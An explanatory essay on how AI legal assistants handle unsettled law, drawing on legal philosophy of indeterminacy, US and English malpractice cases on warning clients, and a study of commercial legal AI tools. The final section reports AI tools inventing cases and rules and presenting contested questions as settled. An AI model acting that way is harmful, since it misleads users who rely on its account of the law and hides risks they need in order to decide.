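# How AI legal assistants should handle unsettled and contested law

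## What unsettled law is, and how it differs from an AI system's own ignorance

An AI legal assistant is a computer program that answers questions about law in ordinary language. Lawyers use these programs to find cases and draft documents, and businesses use them to check contracts and regulatory duties. Self-represented litigants, who bring or defend a case without a lawyer, may have nothing else to consult. Many of the questions users ask have settled answers. For example, a US president must be at least thirty-five years old. Other questions concern unsettled law, where competent lawyers in the jurisdiction would not agree on one answer. An assistant that presents an unsettled question as settled gives its user false certainty. The opposite mistake, presenting a settled question as open, gives the user false doubt.

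### How precedent settles a question

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, courts make law as well as apply it. Each decision is a precedent for later cases, and its weight depends first on the rank of the court. In the US federal system, district courts hold trials, thirteen courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court sits above them all. A federal trial judge in Texas must follow the Supreme Court and the Fifth Circuit, the court of appeals for that region, so their decisions are binding authority there. A decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is only persuasive authority, which means the judge may adopt its reasoning but doesn't have to. Each state also has its own court hierarchy, and its highest court has the final say on that state's law. The same legal question can therefore have different correct answers in Houston and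 Los Angeles.

Only a judgment's holding, the rule on which the outcome depended, is binding in later cases. English lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi*. Any other statement of law in the judgment is dictum, which later judges may find persuasive but need not follow. Lawyers often disagree about where the holding stops. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed a woman to sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer that she said had contained a snail. Lawyers can state the holding narrowly, as a duty that manufacturers owe to consumers of their goods, or broadly, as a duty of care that everyone owes to anyone they can reasonably foresee harming. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced the difficulty to the nature of examples. If a father takes off his hat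 as he enters a church and tells his son to do the same, the son still doesn't know whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether he may put the hat back on once inside.

Precedents can also lose their force. A higher court may reverse a decision on appeal, a later court of sufficient rank may overrule it in a different case, or a legislature may replace the rule by statute. Until then, the decision is good law. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and they did so until the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

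### Five ways a question can be open

- No court has ruled. Lawyers call this a question of first impression. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, in a community that cannot agree whether signing a contract on a Sunday makes it sacrilegious.
- Courts conflict. Until the Supreme Court settled the point in 2020, the Second and Seventh Circuits read the federal ban on sex discrimination at work to cover sexual orientation, and the Eleventh Circuit did not. A conflict of this kind between federal courts of appeals is a circuit split.
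- The standard is vague. Drivers must take reasonable care, and no rule fixes in advance how much care that is for someone who, in Hart's example, is rushing a bleeding man to hospital.
- The leading authority is under threat. Under *Auer v. Robbins* (1997) courts defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations, and Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, points out that the future of this rule turns on the same dispute that divided the Court over *Chevron*.
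- Separate statutes or treaties collide. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (2026), describe researchers who collect marine genetic material on both sides of the line where a coastal state's jurisdiction ends, guided by an Indigenous community's knowledge, and who face three overlapping treaties that leave open how they must share the benefits.

One question can be open in several of these ways. The Sunday contract raises a point that no court has decided, and the word "sacrilegious" is also vague. Some kinds of uncertainty are easier to resolve than others. A Supreme Court ruling ends a circuit split, but no number of rulings will settle every application of the word "reasonable". A threatened precedent binds lower courts until it is overruled, so a trial judge must still apply it. The doubt about its future matters to a client who can afford to appeal,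 or whose plans depend on the rule lasting ten years.

### Missing facts and model uncertainty

Some legal questions look open only because the person asking has left something out. If a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit but doesn't mention the state or the terms of the lease, "it depends" is the correct reply, even though the law may be clear on every version of the facts. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, made this point against scholars who tried to turn easy cases into hard ones by adding details. Walking a dog does not violate the antitrust laws, and a critic would have to invent further facts to argue that it might. Solum wrote of such arguments, "If anything is indeterminate, it is the content of the hypothetical case." A lawyer deals with this kind of uncertainty by asking the client for the missing facts, and an assistant can do the same.

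Model uncertainty, which comes from information the AI system lacks or failed to find, can also be mistaken for unsettled law. An AI legal assistant is built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text that writes by choosing one probable fragment of text after another. On its own, the model can draw only on its training, which stops at some date and covers some courts better than others. Products built for lawyers usually add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program turns the user's question into a search, fetches passages from a database of cases and statutes, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those passages, normally with citations. Newer assistants repeat this process several times, using the first results to decide what to search for next.

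Each step can fail. The database may lack last month's ruling from the state supreme court. The search may find an appellate decision but miss the later one that overruled it, or the model may misread a passage that the search correctly found. More data or a better search can fix the first two failures by supplying the missing ruling, which removes the reason for doubt.

Legal indeterminacy is different because the uncertainty lies in the law itself and would remain for a reader who knew every source. In the circuit split over sexual orientation, an assistant in 2019 with every published federal opinion would have had both the Second Circuit's opinion and the Eleventh Circuit's. Nothing in that collection would have made either binding on a judge in a circuit that had not yet ruled. The split ended because the Supreme Court made a new decision, which no search in 2019 could have found. Nanda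 and colleagues make the same argument about conflicting treaties. A system that treats the conflict as a gap in its own knowledge misdescribes the problem, because it implies that more information could close the gap.

More data still helps with open questions in one respect, because an assistant cannot report a conflict unless it has found both sides. If its search returns only the Second Circuit's opinion, it will state a rule as settled. If the search finds two old conflicting decisions but misses the later ruling that resolved them, it will describe a closed question as open. In both cases the system's ignorance produces a wrong description of the law, and the user cannot detect the error from the wording. Nanda and colleagues note that language models have no built-in mechanism for reliably telling settled questions from contested ones, so their answers to both sound equally confident.

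Calibration, a standard engineering tool for handling uncertainty in a model's answers, needs some care when the subject is law. An assistant is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its statements turn out to be true, so about 70 of every 100 statements to which it gives a probability of 70% should be true. This works for claims that somebody can check, such as "no court has overruled this case", and for forecasts of how likely a court is to decide a case one way. It is much less clear what would count as checking "this contract is valid" while the law is open. A bare figure of 50% is also ambiguous, because it might reflect a thin search or an even division among the courts. A client would want to look further if the search was thin, but plan for either result if the courts were divided.

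Abstention means withholding all or part of an answer because the support for it is too weak. It is a good response to model uncertainty, since an assistant whose search found nothing reliable should not make up a rule. But if abstention amounts to silence, it is a poor response to legal indeterminacy, because it withholds information the client needs. An assistant that has found both sides of a circuit split, for example, can explain that the courts disagree and on what grounds.

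### Do hard questions have right answers?

Philosophers of law have long disagreed about how much of the law is indeterminate, and a few doubt that any of it is. Their positions lead to different views of what an assistant should do when somebody asks what the law is.

Hart held that every general rule has an "open texture". His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers motor-cars, but whether it covers bicycles or roller skates is doubtful. Rules of interpretation cannot remove all such doubts, because they also consist of general words. Hart argued that even careful drafting leaves doubts, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles preferred quiet to cars, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so whoever decides that case must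 make a fresh choice. If Hart was right, an assistant should say without qualification that the rule bans motor-cars. For the toy car, it should say that the question is not yet settled in law, then describe the resemblances to plain cases on which a court could rely.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, thought even the plain cases were less plain than Hart did. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how Fuller used a counterexample to argue that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. In his example, some local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule may not have been meant to keep it out. An assistant that matches words to facts can therefore reach a wrong answer even where the wording looks clearest. Endicott (1997),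 in an Oxford doctoral thesis, took a position near Hart's on the extent of the problem, arguing that nobody can remove vagueness from law and that it leaves some legal requirements indeterminate, though by no means all.

Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's conclusion. He argued that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that the principles still apply when no rule settles a case. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statutes on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin's theory is a kind of interpretivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretivist Theories of Law* (2003) defines as the view that legal rights and duties follow from the scheme of principle that best justifies a community's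 political practices.

Dworkin also argued from the way legal concepts work. A judge has at least a provisional duty to enforce a valid contract and a duty to refuse to enforce one that is not valid. A legislature could create a third category, such as "inchoate" contracts signed by people between sixteen and twenty, which judges may enforce or not as they think best. But lawyers talk about existing law as though every contract is either valid or not valid. If those are the only possibilities, the question about the Sunday contract has a right answer even though the community is deeply divided about it. Dworkin compared it to the question whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, which can have a true answer even though historians are uncertain of it. He allowed that some legal questions may have no right answer but thought them very rare in a mature legal system.

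David Brink, writing in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015), observes that Dworkin's appeal to principles does not fully answer Hart, since words like "injustice" are at least as open-textured as "vehicle". Brink finds a better reply in the difference between disagreement and indeterminacy. If a statute regulates toxic substances, officials may disagree for decades about whether a chemical is toxic, even though it either is or is not. Brink notes that this reply shows that controversy does not imply indeterminacy, but not that every hard case has an answer. In the same newsletter, Stephen Guest adds that a legal proposition can be true even if no one can prove it.

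An assistant built on Dworkin's view could properly argue that the Sunday contract is valid, or that it is not. It would have to present either conclusion as an argument, because the question is unsettled and half the profession can reject even a correct conclusion.

The critical legal scholars, a loose movement most prominent in American law schools in the 1980s, went much further than Hart. Their strongest claim was that existing legal materials allow a judge to justify any result in any case. One of their methods was to pair each rule with a counter-rule. For example, Duncan Kennedy noted that a promise to pay more under an existing contract is unenforceable if the other side gives nothing in return, unless the judge finds that the parties tacitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one. Yablon (1985), in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, wrote that an experienced advocate can always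 find some authority to call controlling, whatever position the client takes. Joseph Singer accepted that judges are often predictable but attributed this to their institutions, customs and ideology. If the strongest claim were true, an assistant could say little about the law beyond forecasting what a given judge would do, and it would have to attach doubt to every legal rule it mentioned, even the minimum age for a president.

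One member of the movement, Girardeau Spann, did argue that the age rule is indeterminate. He suggested that its real principle might be maturity, in which case a court could admit a precocious thirty-four-year-old. Solum answered that an immature eleven-year-old would still be ineligible, so the law would continue to exclude most candidates. He compared the set of all imaginable results in a case with the set of results consistent with the legal materials. Law is determinate for that case if the second set has exactly one member, and indeterminate if the two sets are identical. Between these is what Solum called underdeterminate law, where the legal materials permit more than one result but rule out others. He thought that even the hardest cases were only underdeterminate, and that easy ones "abound", such as the homeowner who eats ice cream at home and breaks no law. Kenneth Kress, in his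 1989 article *Legal Indeterminacy*, also judged the indeterminacy of law to be moderate, and denied that a moderate amount makes courts illegitimate.

The distinction is very useful for giving advice, though a critic of the courts may find it unimpressive because two permissible outcomes already leave the judge a choice. An assistant can first tell the user which outcomes the law excludes, then set out the ones that remain. Of the positions described here, this one fits ordinary legal practice best, and it helps an assistant avoid both false doubt and false certainty.

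It also suggests that the share of open questions depends on who is asking. Solum's later guide for students, the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004), explains that when the law clearly favours one side, the parties to a civil dispute usually prefer to settle rather than pay for a trial, so the cases that go to court are more often the uncertain ones. Overconfidence and disputes about facts bring some clear cases to court too. On his blog Leiter Reports (2024), the philosopher Brian Leiter similarly argues that indeterminacy is mostly found in appeals. A litigator preparing an appeal should therefore encounter unsettled law far more often than a shopkeeper asking about sales tax, so an assistant that hedged equally for both would serve one of them badly.

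The dispute continues, though the Supreme Court took a side on part of it in *Loper Bright*. The majority held that every statute has a "single, best meaning", however impenetrable the text, while the dissent maintained that Congress's instructions sometimes give no answer. Capps tentatively defends a view like the majority's against what he concedes is a broad scholarly consensus. His test is demanding because it requires the law to guide a competent judge to the outcome. An answer that exists but that the judge could only guess, like a number picked by a random-number generator, would not count. Yet even if Capps and the majority are right, a client whose statute no court has interpreted still does not know which meaning a court will find best. Whether competent lawyers would agree on the answer is a separate question about the profession, which an assistant can investigate by reading what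 courts and lawyers have written, without first deciding between Hart and Dworkin.

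## What lawyers must tell clients when the law is unsettled

Lawyers have always had to advise clients on open questions, and US law regulates that advice in two ways. Each state has rules of professional conduct, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose the licence to practise. Malpractice law lets clients sue for losses caused by careless advice. Both were designed for human lawyers, but together they offer the best available standard for what an AI legal assistant should tell its users.

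### The rules of professional conduct

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and every state has adopted some version of them. No rule deals specifically with unsettled law, but several are relevant to it. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes the thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. A lawyer who stops reading at the first relevant case may miss a second court's disagreement and so be unable to tell the client about it.

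Rule 1.4 governs what the lawyer then tells the client. Nebraska's version (Nebraska Judicial Branch, *§ 3-501.4. Communications*) requires a lawyer to explain a matter as far as the client reasonably needs to make informed decisions. The official comment adds that a lawyer in litigation should explain the prospects of success, but ordinarily needn't describe trial strategy in detail. Lawyers may sometimes delay bad news that a client would react to imprudently, but they may not withhold information for their own convenience. The ABA adopted the rule in 1983. According to Washington State Bar News' *RPC 1.4* (2024), the rule's drafters wanted a binding duty because clients so often complained that their lawyers had not kept them informed. Since the rule ties disclosure to the client's decisions, a lawyer should include in the advice any doubt that could change what the client does, and may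 footnote or omit other doubts.

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor* requires lawyers to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice, and its comment entitles the client to the lawyer's "honest assessment", even if it is unwelcome. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) reads this together with the duties of competence and communication, so that a lawyer must pass on material information even to a client who would rather not hear it. When the law is unsettled, a lawyer can also fail this rule by setting out the arguments on both sides and refusing to say which is stronger, because that explains the question without giving advice on it.

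In court, Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims but allows a good-faith argument for extending, modifying or reversing existing law. While *Chevron* was still good law, for example, a lawyer could properly ask the Supreme Court to overrule it. An assistant should help draft such an argument and tell the user that it depends on the court changing existing law.

Rule 3.3(a)(2), which Nebraska has adopted in *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, requires a lawyer to tell the court about known authority in the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client, if the other side has not cited it. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains that an opponent's failure to find the case does not excuse leaving it out. This duty is narrower than the duty to inform the client. Suppose a federal trial judge in Texas is considering a point on which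 the Fifth Circuit has not ruled, and a Ninth Circuit decision hurts the client. The lawyer may leave that decision out of the brief because it is only persuasive authority in Texas, but the client still needs to hear about it before deciding whether to proceed.

Rule 7.1 prohibits misleading communications about a lawyer's services. Under its comment, even a truthful report of past successes can mislead if it creates an unjustified expectation that the next client will get the same result. That risk is greater when the law is unsettled, because earlier wins may have depended on which judge heard the case.

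Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA ethics committee's first on generative AI, applies the existing rules to lawyers who use such tools. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand the technology's capabilities and limits, though they needn't become experts in it. They must also check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require, and may not leave work that calls for professional judgment to the tool. They should consult the client when a tool's output will influence a significant decision, such as when they use AI to evaluate how a lawsuit is likely to end. The opinion is advisory, but it leaves little doubt that lawyers remain responsible for AI-assisted advice on an open question.

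### Judgmental immunity

To win damages for malpractice, a client must prove that the lawyer failed to use the skill, diligence and knowledge that lawyers commonly have, and that the failure caused a loss. Breaking the conduct rules is not enough by itself. Expert witnesses usually testify about what a competent lawyer would have done, and a jury decides.

As an exception for unsettled law, a doctrine called judgmental immunity protects a lawyer from liability for a reasonable error on a point that well-informed lawyers could doubt. Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *Developing Malpractice Issues* traces the state's version to a 1901 decision, in which the court observed that human judgment is fallible and that judges, like lawyers, disagree. Liability for every wrong prediction would give lawyers good reason to stop making predictions.

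The California Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), and repeated in *Aloy v. Mash* (1985), that a lawyer must do reasonable research even where the law is unsettled. A lawyer who guesses wrong is immune from liability only if they did that research. Courts disagree about whether the immunity covers a lawyer who did the research but never told the client that the question was open.

### Wood v. McGrath, North

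Beverly Wood hired the Nebraska firm McGrath, North for her divorce, and one of its lawyers, Timothy Pugh, presented her with a settlement. Her husband held stock options from his employer, Werner Enterprises, some of which had not vested, so he could not use them yet. The settlement left the unvested options out of the marital estate, the property the couple had to divide. It also deducted about $210,489 from the estate's value for capital gains tax the couple might one day owe on their stock. No Nebraska court had decided whether unvested options belong in the estate, or whether to deduct a tax that might never fall due. Courts in other states had decided both questions in ways that would have favoured Wood.

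Wood testified that Pugh told her the settlement gave her 40% of the estate and that a judge would award her between 35% and 50%. She said he never discussed the terms, the alternatives or any reason to refuse, and that she would not have signed had she known a court might decide the two points her way. Even if Pugh's range was accurate, she could not use it to judge the offer, because she didn't know the size of the estate was open to dispute. Paul Galter, one of two lawyers who testified as experts for her, said Pugh should have told her that the agreement raised these issues, explained how they affected her, and described the relevant law, including what courts elsewhere had held.

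The trial judge directed a verdict for the firm on both points. The Nebraska Court of Appeals agreed, holding that judgmental immunity covered Pugh's silence as well as his advice. The state's Supreme Court reversed. In *Wood v. McGrath, North, Mullin & Kratz*, Connolly (1999) wrote for the court that immunity exists because nobody can reliably predict how courts will settle an open question, and that telling a client the question is open requires no prediction. The decision to settle belongs to the client, who bears the risk. Immunity for silence would also encourage lawyers to stop researching as soon as they found that Nebraska law was unsettled.

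The court ordered a new trial to decide whether a lawyer of ordinary skill would have told Wood about the two issues. It did not find Pugh negligent. If Pugh recommended the settlement, he remained immune from liability for that advice.

### Courts that disagree about silence

The Court of Appeals had relied on a California divorce case. In 1970 Stella Davis asked her lawyer, Frank Damrell Sr., whether she had a share in the military pension her husband would draw when he left the Army. Damrell told her the pension was not community property, which California spouses divide equally, and her settlement did not mention the pension. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that such pensions were community property. Damrell, a former judge, had followed the law on pensions closely for years, so he easily met the research condition.

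Davis argued that her lawyer should at least have told her that the question was open, so that she could choose whether to litigate it. Writing for the California Court of Appeal in *Davis v. Damrell*, Racanelli (1981) rejected any such duty. The court reasoned that a lawyer need not raise every alternative "no matter how remote or tenuous", and that requiring a warning about unsettled law would undermine an otherwise sound professional judgment.

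This argument has some merit, because clients pay lawyers for conclusions, and a client who hears every doubt may be no better able to choose. But the court had granted Damrell immunity because the law on federal pensions was substantially uncertain in 1970, so the alternative Davis wanted to hear about was not remote. Connolly also thought the California court had overlooked who bears the risk.

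The Massachusetts case of Ralph Williams shows how much a client can lose when a lawyer sounds certain about unsettled law. In 1975 Williams asked the Boston firm Gaston Snow whether he could give up his future interests in two family trusts without owing tax. The firm wrote that he would owe no federal gift tax. The US Tax Court had twice held that, to avoid the tax, a person must give up such an interest within a reasonable time of learning about it, and Williams had known of his for years. The Eighth Circuit had reversed the second decision in 1973, ruling that the time ran from the date the interest vested. That ruling did not bind courts in Massachusetts, and the federal tax authority had not accepted it. Williams and his two siblings gave up their interests. In 1982 the US Supreme Court adopted the Tax Court's stricter rule by six votes to three, and all three siblings owed gift tax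 with interest.

In *Williams v. Ely*, Wilkins (1996), writing for the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, accepted that the firm's reading of the law had been reasonable. The court still held the firm negligent, because the "apparent certainty" of its opinion kept the clients from weighing the risk and choosing another plan. They could have kept their interests, or filed gift tax returns, which would have started a three-year limit on any claim by the tax authority. The firm argued that Ralph and one of his siblings knew it was not guaranteeing its opinion, but the court held that this was no defence to a negligent failure to warn.

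When Gaston Snow gave its advice in *Williams*, published decisions of the Tax Court and the Eighth Circuit already conflicted, and the trial judge found that a competent estate planning lawyer would have mentioned the conflict. Toner (1998), in *Attorney Liability in the Wake of Williams v. Ely*, saw *Williams* as an expansion of liability that might leave lawyers wondering whether they could safely give opinions, since the law may later shift in unforeseen ways. That worry would be fair if the change in *Williams* had been unforeseeable.

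Nebraska has since narrowed its own rule. In *Kozal v. Snyder* (2022), the owners of several liquor stores had lost their licences after local citizens objected. Their lawyer, Andrew Snyder, appealed and won, but he had not named the objectors as parties. The Nebraska Supreme Court later held that this omission deprived the courts of jurisdiction, so the victory was void. Snyder emailed his clients that this was his fault. When they sued him, a majority of the same court held that his choice was immune from liability because the law on whom to name had been unsettled. It also held that he had no duty to tell the clients about the doubt, because *Wood* applied only to settlements. Quoting *Davis* and a Florida case, *Crosby v. Jones*, with approval, the majority reasoned that lawyers are trained to interpret the law and should not have to take direction from clients on its fine points.

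Justice Papik dissented on the duty to warn. Papik argued that advising clients about legal risk is part of a lawyer's professional judgment rather than an intrusion on it, and that Rule 1.4 is not limited to settlements. Papik also pointed out that the lawyer in *Crosby* had relied on precedents from the court that would hear the case, so the law in that case had looked settled. Courts in Massachusetts, Georgia and New Mexico, and a federal court in Michigan, had declined to extend immunity to lawyers who did not tell clients that the law was unsettled.

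Alaska's Supreme Court has gone beyond a duty to warn. Hinshaw's *Attorney Who Failed to Challenge Uncertainty in the Law* (2013) describes *L.D.G. v. Robinson*, in which a drunken customer left a bar and killed a woman, and her estate sued the bar. It was then unsettled whether Alaska law allowed the bar to share the blame with the killer. The bar's lawyer did not try to bring the killer into the lawsuit, and the bar alone faced a judgment of $945,911.95. The court held that the bar had at least a viable claim that its lawyer should have advised the prudent course in light of that uncertainty. It drew on an earlier adoption case, in which a law firm was unsure whether a federal statute on Native American children required a special form of consent from the surrogate mother. The firm should have obtained that consent anyway. When an easy step will protect the client whichever way the courts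 rule, advising the client to take it may be more useful than analyzing the question.

American courts have no uniform malpractice standard for lawyers who don't tell a client that the law is unsettled. The least demanding courts require only that the lawyer research the question. Nebraska adds a possible duty to warn the client before a settlement, and Massachusetts applies ordinary negligence to any failure to tell the client about the uncertainty. The Massachusetts approach fits Rule 1.4 best as a target for an AI legal assistant.

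### General and specific warnings in English law

English courts ask whether a reasonably competent solicitor, a lawyer who advises clients directly, would have warned the client that a court might read a document or statute differently. In *Queen Elizabeth's Grammar School v Banks Wilson* (2001), a solicitor advised a school on a restriction over its land while a dispute with a neighbour was developing. The Court of Appeal held that there was enough doubt about the restriction's meaning to require a warning, without deciding what the restriction meant.

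A solicitor can be at fault for giving correct advice without qualifying it. Mr Balogun was about to rent premises for a restaurant and needed access to a ventilation shaft. His lease and the landlord's own lease did not match, so his right to use the shaft was open to argument. In 3PB's *The Balogun v Boyes Sutton & Perry Decision* (2017), the barrister Matthew Cannings explains that the Court of Appeal agreed with the solicitor that Balogun had the right. The court still found a breach of duty, because the solicitor should have warned him of the risk and had the draft lease amended to remove it. Balogun recovered nothing, since neither landlord had ever disputed his right and he could prove no loss. Cannings concedes that it seems counterintuitive to find a lawyer negligent for failing to say that correct advice might be wrong. The decision makes more sense given that Balogun had not yet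 signed when he was advised, and changing a few words would have ended the doubt.

The fullest treatment came later that year in a tax case. In 1998 Iain Barker was about to sell his company and wanted to avoid tax on his shares. A specialist firm, Baxendale Walker, sold him a scheme that placed the shares in an offshore trust for the company's employees. His family could also benefit from the trust after he died. The tax exemption did not apply if the trust could "at any time" benefit people connected with a shareholder like Barker. The firm thought his relatives would no longer count as connected with him once he was dead. More than ten years later the UK tax authority disagreed, and Barker settled for about £11.3 million.

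The courts considered two warnings that the firm might have given Barker. The general one was that the tax authority might challenge any tax avoidance scheme and might win. The specific one was that this scheme might fail because his family could benefit after his death. The trial judge held that the firm should have given the general warning, but found that it would not have deterred Barker. The specific warning would have stopped him, but the judge held that the firm had no duty to give it, because the firm's reading of the statute was probably right and several experienced advisers had looked at the scheme without raising the point.

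The Court of Appeal reversed. Asplin (2017), in *Barker v Baxendale*, set out principles for deciding when a solicitor must warn that a court may disagree:

- The answer depends heavily on the facts.
- If the provision is clear, the solicitor will very probably not need to qualify the advice.
- A solicitor whose reading is correct, or at least not negligent, may still have to point out the risk.
- A duty to warn is more likely if litigation has begun or someone has already raised the point, though neither is essential.
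- The test is not a matter of percentages, and the rival readings need not be finely balanced.

Under the last principle, the need for a warning can depend on what is at stake. A lawyer may need to warn a client about a one-in-five chance of losing a house, but not about an even chance of losing the price of a lunch. In Barker's case, the potential tax bill was very large, the firm's fee was about £2.4 million, and the scheme was aggressive enough to make a challenge likely. The whole scheme also depended on the doubtful point.

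Asplin gave no weight to the other advisers' failure to spot the problem. One was an accountant who had relied on the firm's expertise, and another was a barrister who had written a book with its owner. An AI system that counts how many sources agree can mistake repetition for independent support, since ten articles that repeat one law firm's view are little better evidence than the first.

### What carries over to an AI assistant

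A standing notice that an AI system can make mistakes, and that users should consult a lawyer, is a general warning. The same notice appears under an answer about the minimum age for a president and under one about a circuit split, so users cannot tell from it which answer to doubt. The finding that a general warning would not have stopped Barker concerns one wealthy man and one scheme, but it plausibly applies to other people who have seen the same notice many times. Asplin also held that a lawyer's advice and any appropriate warning about its risks "are one and the same". An assistant that followed this principle would include in its answer the fact that a point is unsettled.

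Galter's evidence in *Wood* and the Alaska decisions suggest that the user should be told which point is open, how it affects the decision at hand, what courts elsewhere have said about it, and whether some affordable step would avoid the problem. Where the materials favour one reading, Rule 2.1 supports saying so. The objection in *Davis* still has some force, because an assistant can list twenty remote possibilities in seconds and the user must read them all. The English test is a sensible filter because it leaves out doubts that are slight or matter little to the user.

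Applying that filter requires facts about the client. A solicitor usually knows what the client is planning and how much money is involved, while an assistant may have only a single question. It can ask for these facts, as a lawyer would at a first meeting. If the user doesn't reply, it can state its assumptions about the stakes.

Other parts of the lawyer's position do not apply to AI assistants. An assistant holds no licence, so no disciplinary body can suspend it. Whether its advice to the public amounts to unauthorised practice of law is a separate question. Judgmental immunity is also a poor model for how an assistant should behave, because courts created it to protect lawyers from liability for honest errors, and designers can learn very little from it about what users need to hear.

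The reasoning in *Kozal* doesn't hold when the user has no lawyer. The majority thought that a trained professional should decide fine points of procedure without having to consult the client. Self-represented litigants have to decide those points alone, including whom to name in an appeal, so they need to know when the answer is uncertain. They may also hear only the assistant's account of the law. The comment to Rule 3.3 explains that an advocate may ordinarily present one side of a case because the opponent will present the other, but there is no opponent in a private conversation with an assistant.

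A lawyer who uses an AI assistant still owes the same duties to the client and the court, and courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed AI-written work without checking it. The assistant should give the lawyer what they need to meet those duties. Rule 3.3(a)(2) covers only authority that the lawyer knows about, so an assistant that finds an adverse Fifth Circuit decision and drops it from a draft without saying so leaves a Texas lawyer unable to comply. The assistant can still write a one-sided brief if it tells the lawyer about the adverse case separately. It should also flag open questions that the client may need to decide, without assuming that the lawyer will want to pass on every detail.

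Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to keep the client informed while the representation lasts, and in 1984 Gaston Snow did tell Ralph Williams that the Supreme Court's decision applied to him. Many assistants, by contrast, have no further contact with a user after the conversation ends. When answering an open question, an assistant should therefore give the date through which its research is current and name any pending event, such as an appeal, that could change the answer, so that the user knows when to check again.

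Advice also reaches people who didn't ask for it. Only Ralph Williams received the gift tax advice directly from Gaston Snow, but his brother and sister relied on it too. The court found that the siblings were also clients, and added that a lawyer may owe a duty even to non-clients who the lawyer knows will rely on the work. People can forward an assistant's answer too, often by copying a single paragraph. The next reader will probably never see a warning in a separate notice at the bottom of the screen, so the warning belongs in the same sentence as the conclusion or the one after it.

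## How legal AI tools have failed on contested questions

The best-known error of legal AI is inventing cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. An assistant can also mislead its user with real cases by misdescribing them, missing a later ruling that overruled them, or leaving out courts that disagree. Evidence of these errors comes from tests of commercial products and from courts that have dealt with them.

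### The first systematic test

In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested AI research tools that the two dominant legal publishers were selling to lawyers (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They registered their 202 legal questions before the test so that they could not later select the ones the tools handled badly. Seventy of the questions concerned circuit splits, overturned cases or recent changes in the law. One asked whether, in the Sixth Circuit, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Another 80 were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course. Of the rest, 22 rested on a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

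All three commercial products used retrieval-augmented generation, and their publishers had made big claims for it. LexisNexis, for example, advertised linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free". (A hallucination is false output that a language model presents as fact.) The researchers also tested GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, without search. They told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so its results are weak evidence of how it would otherwise have expressed doubt.

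Graders with legal training marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if its statements were true and it cited valid authority for the main ones. They counted it as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the point. Refusals, irrelevant answers and correct statements without citations counted as incomplete. A fourth grader, who had only the written criteria, re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

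| Tool | What it searched | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis's cases, statutes and guidance | 65% | 18% | about 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations | 42% | 25% | about 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers | 20% | 62% | about 1 in 6 |

The commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include something false. Ask Practical Law AI was less safe than it looks in the table, because it gave a substantive answer to only 38% of the questions, and nearly half of those answers were hallucinated.

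Questions about splits and changes in the law produced slightly more hallucinations than the rest, but bar exam questions also produced many. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates do not estimate how often lawyers would encounter errors in ordinary work. The grading favoured the tools by counting a true answer as correct even if it did not fully address the question. A tool could state one circuit's rule accurately, never mention that another circuit had rejected it, and still pass. The study therefore measures false certainty less well than false statements about law.

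### Kinds of failure

Some of the errors that Magesh and colleagues found were inventions. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. According to the tool, this paragraph made certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court could not excuse a late filing. A Supreme Court decision on a related rule suggests that these deadlines are not jurisdictional.

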